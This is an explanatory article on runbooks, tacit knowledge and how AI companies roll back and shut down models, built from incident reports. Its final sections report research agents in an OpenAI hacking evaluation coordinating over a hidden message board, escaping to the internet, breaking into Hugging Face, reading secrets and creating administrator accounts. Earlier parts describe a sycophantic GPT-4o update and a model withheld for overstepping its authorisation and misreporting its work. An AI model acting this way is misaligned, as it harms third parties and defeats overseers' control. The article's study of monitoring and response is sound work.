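# Runbooks and tacit knowledge in deploying and shutting down frontier AI

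## What are runbooks and tacit knowledge?

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, reaches users as a service that runs continuously on many processors. The service sometimes fails, and staff at the company that runs it have to notice the failure, find its cause and fix it, if necessary by switching the model off. They follow written procedures, called runbooks, for part of this work, but they also rely on things they have learned on the job and never written down, such as which alarm usually means nothing, whom to call at night, and when a graph looks wrong even though no number on it has crossed a limit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit knowledge.

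### The written procedure

A runbook is a written, versioned procedure for a particular operation or fault. It has a trigger (the event that prompts staff to start), steps, checks that show whether the steps worked, and an owner who keeps it correct.

Cloud companies use the word more loosely. *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines a runbook as a documented process to achieve a specific outcome, whoever carries it out. A companion AWS page, *Runbook*, limits runbooks to "well understood events" and to the minimum information the job needs. Its example is a website update: staff upload the new content, point the site to it, check that it displays properly and remove the old content. The restriction to well-understood events matters for frontier AI because people can write steps only for faults they have met before or imagined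 in enough detail, and some of what has gone wrong with frontier models was new to the people on duty.

A runbook is easy to confuse with a checklist, a policy or an emergency plan. If a newly released chat model starts to return garbled answers, the runbook lists, in order, the steps an engineer takes to bring the old model back. A checklist has items such as "previous version still available?" and is written for readers who already know how to find out. AWS treats checklists as the simplest form of runbook, and hospitals have tested them in trials. A policy sets out what the company allows and who may decide, for instance that the head of safety can order a model withdrawn, but gives no steps. An emergency plan covers a class of events whose details nobody can foresee. It sets out who takes charge and who informs customers and authorities, and refers staff to runbooks for procedures worked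 out beforehand.

"Playbook" has the least settled meaning of these words. In AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues*, staff use a playbook to find the cause of an issue and then a runbook to deal with it. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, treats the two words as synonyms. She complains that writers, afraid of leaving something out, make these documents so long that on-call staff cannot find the line they need. She also thinks it is unrealistic to assume that any of them is ever complete.

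Versioning a runbook means giving each edition a date, the name of a reviewer and a note of what changed, and keeping the old editions on file. The date helps readers judge whether the instructions still fit the system, which may have changed since. The reviewer gives the steps a second check before anyone needs them in a hurry. Old editions matter most after an incident, when the people writing the postmortem (the account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow) can compare what staff did with the instructions they had at the time.

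The hard part of runbooks is keeping them current. AWS wants them kept in one central place and updated as part of managing every change. *On-Call*, a chapter from the handbook of the engineers who keep Google's services running, asks the engineer on duty to update an alert's runbook entry whenever the alert goes off. This practice conflicts somewhat with formal review, which slows down the edits that keep the text current.

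### Knowledge that stays unwritten

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gave one reason why not everything is written down. He distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Knowing that Turin is in Italy is knowledge of a fact, while a pianist's knowledge of how to play is, for Ryle, a different kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that most philosophers long accepted this distinction, but that they have reopened the dispute in the last twenty years.

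Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. If every intelligent act required a person to consider a proposition first, nobody would ever begin, because considering a proposition can also be done well or badly and so would require considering another one first. Critics reply that people act on facts without first contemplating them, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob. A variant that Ryle took from Lewis Carroll is harder to dismiss when applied to operators' work. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the rule that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student understands the rule but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding more rules does not help. A runbook can have the same problem. One entry may begin "if the error rate is abnormal" and another may define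 "abnormal", but someone still has to recognise that the case at hand fits the definition.

Ryle also argued that facts are not enough for skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still can't swim. Intellectualists, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, answer that the beginner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in the practical way a swimmer does. Many critics find this obscure. Pavese tries to clarify it using the model of a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that the system can already execute. Whether or not that rescues intellectualism, it suggests a decent test for a runbook, which is whether the intended reader can already carry out each step. "Drain traffic from the cluster" is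 a complete instruction for someone who has done it before, but a reader who hasn't would find it almost useless.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the claim "There are things that we know but cannot tell" and proposed an explanation. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. Focusing fully on the movements disrupts the ride. Polanyi argued that recognition works the same way. A witness could know a face at a glance, but when British police built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, the composite was still only one clue among others. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but they can't use that knowledge until they learn at the bedside how to apply it.

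People can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. Polanyi argued that this works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the instruction and the act, and in doing so discovers what the teacher could not say. He conceded that motion studies can identify some elements of a skill and that this helps in training, though the studies miss the knack of putting the elements together. His concession leaves room for the interview methods researchers use to draw knowledge out of experts.

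The sociologist Harry Collins, who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, thought that Polanyi had made the subject more mysterious than it is. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to know.
- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like the cyclist's balance.
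- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats the bread.

Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that no one can foresee a way to do the same for collective knowledge. He also warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to someone who lacks them, because people acquire each kind by spending time with someone who has it.

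Runbooks are best at recording relational knowledge, which people can add a line at a time as soon as they notice it is missing. Somatic knowledge plays a small part in work done at a keyboard. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the trained ability to spot a bad graph, which readers can't acquire from a written description. A runbook can store only the results of collective knowledge, such as an agreed threshold, and not the group's sense of when that threshold no longer makes sense.

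A recent case has both relational and collective knowledge in it. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using a software-package server as a message board, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and of what the messages between agents meant. That looks like relational knowledge: somebody knew, and the people who needed it had not heard. On June 27, in between, responders had followed an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the server in this way, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A missing line of text explains that advice less well. To judge that agents in a test of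 hacking skill have gone beyond the ordinary, a team needs a shared sense of the ordinary, and there had been little time to form one. (Collins's terms do not appear in OpenAI's report, so this sorting is an interpretation.)

### What the operators look after

The core of a deployed model is its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and a public release starts from a checkpoint. Serving software loads the weights onto processors, spreads requests among those processors and returns the answers. The system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation to instruct the model, so changing a few words can alter behaviour for every user while the weights stay the same. Safety filters, often smaller models called classifiers, screen requests and answers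 and block some of them.

Rollback means returning a deployed model, prompt or configuration to an earlier version. Since these parts change on separate schedules, restoring one can produce a combination that nobody has tested, such as last month's weights with this month's system prompt.

Developers also operate models that customers never see. Training runs produce new checkpoints, and evaluation runs measure what a checkpoint can do. Evaluations usually take place inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems, and developers may deliberately leave out safeguards there. In the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had left out its production classifiers to measure the models' full hacking ability, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A runbook for the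 public service would have been of limited help, because it relies on filters and user complaints.

On-call staff must answer alerts during a given period, usually in rotation. At Google, they start a shift by reading the notes from the previous one, reduce the harm to users before looking for a full repair, and send notes to the next engineer when they finish. In a serious incident, a named person called the incident commander takes over, directs the response and assigns tasks. The title varies between companies. For example, Evernote, a software company whose practice Google's chapter describes, calls in an "incident manager" and picks a scribe and a communications lead. "Model owner" is a looser title for the person or team responsible for a particular model, who knows what changed in its latest version and why.

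New on-call staff need more than the documents. Google describes a team of seven, four of them new hires, that had three months to take over three services. They studied about two dozen topics, including how to roll back a bad software release, and role-played past incidents. They also read and updated the playbooks. The more experienced members then watched the outgoing team's shifts before taking over with that team as backup. Most of Google's teams expect a new hire to need three to nine months to prepare. This is one company's account of its own practice, with no comparison group, but the amount of training suggests that the playbooks don't contain everything staff need to know.

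### A sample entry

The following entry is illustrative. No laboratory wrote it, and its numbers are placeholders for values that a real team would have to measure.

> **Return the chat model to its previous version**
>
> **Trigger:** within 24 hours of a release, more than 2% of answers are empty or garbled for ten minutes in a row.
>
> **Owner:** model owner, chat service.
>
> **Steps:**
> 1. Open an incident ticket. Stop the rollout.
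> 2. List what changed: weights, system prompt, safety filters, serving software.
> 3. **[Needs judgement]** Decide whether the release caused the fault and whether the previous version is safe to bring back.
> 4. Send 5% of traffic to the previous version, with its own system prompt and filters.
> 5. If fewer than 0.5% of those answers are faulty after ten minutes, move the remaining traffic.
> 6. Keep the faulty version and its logs for the postmortem.
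>
> **Check that it worked:** faulty answers stay below 0.5% in every region for 30 minutes, and the standard safety test passes.
>
> **Call the incident commander if:** step 3 takes longer than 15 minutes, the check fails, or the model has produced dangerous material or acted outside its permissions.
>
> **Version:** 3.2, 14 September 2026. Reviewer: serving team lead. Replaces 3.1 (adds the filters to step 4).

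Most of this can be automated. AWS's *REL08-BP01 Use runbooks for standard activities such as deployment* recommends starting from a manual process that works and then turning it into code, and a script could carry out steps 4 and 5 more reliably than a tired engineer. Step 3 is harder to automate. Google advises undoing a faulty change promptly "if safe and appropriate", and most of the difficulty is in judging whether it is. Google gives the example of a fault that has corrupted data, which a rollback alone does not repair. With a language model, staff may have replaced the earlier version because users had found a way around its filters. The runbook's owner could add a list of versions that nobody should restore, which would help except in cases the list doesn't cover. The engineer also has little time to think, since by Google's reckoning a service that promises 99.99% availability can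 be down for only about 15 minutes a quarter.

### What outsiders can see

Frontier laboratories keep their runbooks private, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has an entry like the one above, how old it is, or whether anyone follows it. The public evidence is indirect. OpenAI's incident report mentions an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and describes additions the company is making to it, including triggers for escalation and clearer rules on who may pause, end or restore an activity. The report also gives a rule that could come from a runbook. If the teams that receive a severe alert about a model's behaviour cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies the time limit and the default action, but the people on duty must judge what counts as conclusive.

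An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams work through possible scenarios in preparedness exercises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays October 2026 reporting by the news site Axios. The statement provides very little information about what staff would do in a real emergency.

The remaining evidence consists of other incident reports from 2024 to 2026, developers' published safety plans, surveys, and research from fields such as medicine and nuclear power. A company that reports its own incident has seen the logs but also has a reputation to protect. The guidance from AWS and Google draws on experience, but it gives no measurements to support its claims that runbooks reduce errors. Research in medicine and nuclear power includes such measurements, but the people studied do different work, mostly with equipment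 that changes far more slowly than a frontier model.

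## How are frontier models released and rolled back?

Staff usually test and approve a change to a deployed model, release it to a small share of users, watch what happens as that share grows, and undo the change if something goes wrong. Companies can write rules for much of this, such as which tests a candidate must pass, how much traffic it gets on the first day, what error rate sets off an alarm, and which version to restore. Rules help less with faults that the tests do not measure. OpenAI had one such fault in April 2025, and Anthropic had several in 2025 and 2026. Testers or users had often noticed something odd well before the companies' measurements confirmed it.

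### Approving an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a candidate update for ChatGPT went through that spring. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage.

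It is harder to set a pass mark for a vibe check than for an offline evaluation or an A/B test. OpenAI relied on its testers to catch problems that the automated tests might miss. They had internalised the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI credited them with "judgment and taste".

The April update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score the model's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged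 them to act on impulse.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. No test in the approval process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. But a model could violate that section and still pass every check that could block its release.

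OpenAI released the April update to GPT-4o because its metrics were good, although a few testers were uneasy about it. It later called this "the wrong call". The testers' unease now seems justified, but OpenAI did not report how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If the testers had doubts about every one, overruling them in April was more reasonable than it now appears.

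OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they were sure the model was falling short. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. That took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. A runbook could easily contain this sequence of a quick prompt edit followed by a slower replacement of the model. The trigger would have been harder to write, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy on which to set a threshold. Staff had to decide for themselves that two days of complaints amounted to a fault.

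OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer post on May 2, it also faulted the approval process. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a personality bug.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release approval process, so that staff could routinely check for the problem that had surprised them in April. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to acting on "qualitative signals" even when the A/B results look good. Acting on these signals gives more weight to testers' judgement, which remains unwritten. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly. A precise number would probably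 make the rule worse, since testers are most useful for finding faults that nobody has named yet.

OpenAI later blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, because of the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*, the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its work to users.

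A month later OpenAI released an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI disclosed these results in a technical addendum, in keeping with its 2025 promise to explain the known limitations of small updates. It had also listed hallucination among the possible reasons to block a launch, but that criterion evidently doesn't stop every release that makes errors more frequent, so somebody still has to weigh the errors against the improvement.

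### Noticing that something is wrong

Approval tests never cover everything, so companies release changes gradually and monitor them afterward. Anthropic tries changes to its Claude models on small "canary" groups before a wider release, and runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks. Three faults still got through in August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how.

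On August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same server.

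On August 25, a faulty configuration made some models occasionally pick very unlikely words or characters, so a few users who asked a question in English found Thai in the answer.

The history of the remaining fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude, when running on Google's TPU chips, sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a token is a word or part of a word), and wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens, and without it that operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. A comment beside the workaround could have recorded why the engineers added it. Neither better documentation nor better interviews with experts could have revealed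 that it was also hiding the deeper bug, because nobody knew that, even tacitly.

Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. The token-selection bug was especially hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

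Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 23, 2026, traces another run of complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. The API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected.

One change was a misjudgment of what users would prefer, not a bug. In high-effort mode Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks at medium effort, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that these measurements were wrong. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and in April it reversed the decision.

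Another change was meant to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software clear the reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

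The last change added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep most final answers under 100 words and the text between its actions under 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

| Fault or change | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
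|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 (later on some platforms) | 30 |
| Very unlikely words and characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Bug in finding probable tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | 10 and 18 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
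| Word limits in the prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March 2026, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Some users did their own analysis. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become more inclined to start editing before it had done its research (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). The postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit, though the symptoms match. Fortune (2026) reported that other users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Anthropic credited users with making it possible to identify and fix the faults.

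After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These measures might not have caught the 2026 faults, because those were in Claude Code and evaluations that called the API directly would have missed them. The April 2026 measures focus on the product. Anthropic now requires a broad set of evaluations, run separately for each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It wants more staff to use the exact version that the public gets. For any change that "could trade off against intelligence", it has promised a broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period (a wait before the change goes further).

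The gate for prompt changes is a good rule because it applies to all of them, so nobody has to decide whether a particular edit is risky. The soak period, however, depends on an engineer recognising that a change could make the model less capable. The engineers who wrote the March 26 change thought of it as an efficiency improvement, so they might not have recognised that risk.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to notice than faults that make answers worse, because a monitor can count failed requests but has trouble detecting a worse answer. In *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status notice from November 27, Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after announcing that staff had found the cause of some errors.

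Data from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. Monitors were also less reliable for the generative AI services, where 11.0% of the incidents they raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

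In one example of a written trigger, a Microsoft monitor raised a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over the past 60 minutes, and the alert linked to a troubleshooting guide. A lower percentage or a shorter period would catch more faults but cause more false alarms. Setting the threshold takes considerable judgement, even though applying it takes none.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how new the products were. Nearly half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Invalid output, which users often have to report, made up 14.5% of the serious incidents. The data come from one company and stop in early 2024, so the gap may well have narrowed since. But Anthropic's experience in 2025 and 2026 suggests that it has not closed for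 faults in answer quality.

### Undoing the change

Rollback is the standard remedy for a bad change, but it made up only 15.2% of the remedies in the serious generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues sorted by hand. The most common remedy, at 22.4%, was a fix improvised for the situation. In one case, engineers blocked a malicious user who was getting around a limit, then switched on a check to enforce it. Another 19.7% of the incidents cleared up by themselves. Only 7.6% were resolved by fixing the code, which takes too long when customers are waiting.

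Improvisation was even more common in Microsoft's other services, at 54.7%, so these figures don't show that AI services are unusually dependent on engineers improvising. If anything, a quick improvised fix was sufficient less often for AI services. The average generative AI incident took 1.12 units of time to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for incidents in other services. The units are unspecified because Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the real durations.

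Staff resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, and Chen and colleagues conclude that guides significantly speed up the work. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because people write guides for faults they already understand, which would probably be quicker to fix anyway. Staff also resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, and monitors often attach the guide automatically, so the effect of the guide is hard to separate from that of early detection.

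Engineers sometimes know exactly which change to undo but can't undo it. On December 11, 2024, this problem kept ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video service Sora partly or completely offline for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the afternoon.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters of machines, which it manages with a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does the work for users. The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but OpenAI's services needed the control plane to look up one another's network addresses.

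That day, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service to collect measurements from the control planes. A configuration mistake made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the load from each request grew with the size of the cluster. OpenAI had tested the service in a cluster that was too small to show the problem. Before the release, staff had checked the service's use of processor time and memory, which was what worried them, but they had no check for the load on the control plane. The machines also kept copies of the addresses they had looked up, so services kept working for up to 20 minutes after the control plane failed. By the time the damage became visible, the rollout had reached most of the clusters.

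Engineers received alerts at 3:13 in the afternoon and had identified the cause by 3:16, when customers were only beginning to notice. They needed to remove the new service, but they could only do that through the control plane, which the service had overloaded. To regain access, they worked in parallel to shrink the clusters to reduce the load, block network access to the control plane so that no new requests could arrive, and give it more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after they had found the cause.

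A runbook entry that said "remove the faulty service" would have been correct but wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI's tools for detecting and reversing bad changes relied on the part of the system that had failed. Afterwards the company promised to build emergency access so that engineers could reach the control plane in any circumstances, and to make the data plane less dependent on it. It also said it would release bad changes on purpose to test whether its systems detect and reverse them.

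Emergency runbooks can have the same weakness. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance for companies whose business depends on AI agents, warns against storing them in a system that relies on the infrastructure they are meant to restore. AWS recommends keeping them in a separate location that is almost always available, with offline copies for on-call staff. It calls badly stored runbooks the most common and most dangerous failure of this kind, but gives no figures. The same advice applies to passwords, phone lists and the chat program engineers use to coordinate their response.

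This advice conflicts slightly with AWS's general preference for keeping runbooks in one central place. An offline copy can go out of date, and an engineer who follows an old copy during an emergency could restore the wrong version. Whoever edits the central runbook also has to replace the offline copies.

AWS also suggests that staff talk through emergency procedures every quarter and carry them out twice a year in a non-production environment. Such drills would reveal missing passwords and dead links, but might not have exposed OpenAI's problem, which appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

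Staff should keep monitoring a service even after a successful rollback. On January 14, 2026, a deployment reduced the capacity available to two Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) lists a fix at 09:34 UTC, a second announcement at 10:16 that staff had identified the issue, and another fix at 13:31. Anthropic closed the incident at 14:17. A runbook can require a period of normal service before staff declare an incident resolved.

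Restarting a paused system can itself cause an incident. OpenAI (2026) reported that, on March 4, 2026, a circuit breaker (a safeguard that halts automatic actions) had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software kept queueing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service. Errors rose for about 30 minutes while engineers reassigned capacity by hand. OpenAI said it would add safeguards to stop large batches from running after a long pause. A written restart procedure could similarly have engineers check the queued changes, delete any that are out of date and release the rest a few at a time.

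## Who decides to stop a run that looks wrong?

During an outage, customer complaints and error counts soon make it clear whether something is wrong. Staff have much less evidence during training runs and evaluations. No customer is waiting for the results, researchers often want to see what a model does without its safeguards, and the run may be intended to produce odd behaviour. Somebody still has to judge when the behaviour is odd enough to stop the run, knowing that stopping wastes expensive computing time.

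OpenAI's staff faced this decision several times in the summer of 2026, before and after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The main sources are OpenAI's technical report and a shorter post it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was still reviewing its staff's decisions at the time.

### The warnings and the responses

OpenAI meant the agents in its cybersecurity evaluations and many of its training runs to work alone and offline, but it let them fetch software packages from a shared server. In late May, an internal team saw an agent's message-board activity on that server.

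On June 27 a security tool flagged a port sweep (a scan for ways into other machines) inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network and as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

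The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were back on the public internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

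Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets (such as stored passwords and keys) from the company's cloud systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. Later that day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and worked out that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs.

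By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads involving the responsible family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers) related to the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it also shut down a newly discovered, little-used checkpoint from the same family.

### Judgement, communication and inventory

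OpenAI admits "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". That phrase covers at least three problems, and fixing one would do little for the others.

One is the **judgement of the staff on duty** on June 27. They already knew about the message board and the agents' movement through the network, and OpenAI doesn't explain why they advised that the run could continue. They may have thought such activity was ordinary in a test of hacking skill, trusted the sandbox to contain it, or never been told what would justify a stop. It's also unclear whether the decision was theirs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the on-call staff determined that the run could continue, but OpenAI says only that they "advised" this, not whom they advised or whether anyone more senior agreed.

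We could also easily judge these people unfairly, because everyone now reads the June 27 alert knowing what happened in July, and OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts had come to nothing. The company seems unsure how much to blame itself. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post of the same day it wrote "should have".

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have protected Hugging Face, either. When OpenAI cut off the agents on July 5, it repaired the flaws it had found and resumed on July 7, and new runs got out through a flaw it hadn't found. An earlier stop could easily have had the same result if OpenAI had made the same repairs and restarted as quickly. The decision to resume therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the advice of June 27. OpenAI doesn't say who made that decision or what evidence they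 asked for.

The failure OpenAI documents best is that **information did not get from one team to another**. By July 5, at least two groups had come across the agents' messages, the internal team in May and the responders in June, but the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed. OpenAI does not say how this happened. Either group may have written a ticket that nobody read, told a manager who didn't pass it on, or told no one.

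The gap probably affected the repair. Responders treated July 5 as a server break-in and took sensible steps for one. They revoked the credentials, fixed the vulnerabilities and rebuilt the machine. If they had known that agents in supposedly separate runs had been helping one another for weeks, they would have had a reason to investigate the models too. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

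Passing the message on might not have been enough, though. The June responders knew about the board and still saw no need to stop the run. The leaders in July might also have let the run continue after hearing about it.

The checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on July 29 suggests that its inventory of what was running was incomplete. OpenAI doesn't say who was using the checkpoint, why the earlier search missed it or how it was found. The stop on July 25 is also slightly puzzling, because staff had reported the whole family shut down two days earlier. It may have been a formal order extending the ban to derivative models, or something may still have been running.

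OpenAI attributes no harm to the stray checkpoint, but the problem is general. "Shut down every model in this family" is easy to write in a runbook, but whoever carries it out needs a list of every copy and every job. No engineer, however experienced, can remember everything that hundreds of colleagues have started. Of the three failures, this is the one that better records could most clearly fix, provided software keeps them up to date. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. As OpenAI describes it, the tool covers evaluations, so whether it would have found this checkpoint depends on what the checkpoint was doing.

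### A pause unless staff can rule it out

OpenAI announced a new approach on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and gave more detail in the technical report eight days later. Automated monitors read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as for breaching a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people who answer may end the experiment themselves. Under the 30-minute rule, the paged teams should then pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software to terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page quickly, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

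This rule will be part of a wider misalignment protocol that OpenAI was still writing in August. The protocol will set a required response for each level of severity. Behaviours that trigger escalation will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. The protocol will also settle who decides on pauses, restarts, isolating systems and notifying outsiders, but OpenAI has not named the people or roles that will make these decisions. It has said publicly that the teams that receive the page may stop a run, but has not yet said who may restart one.

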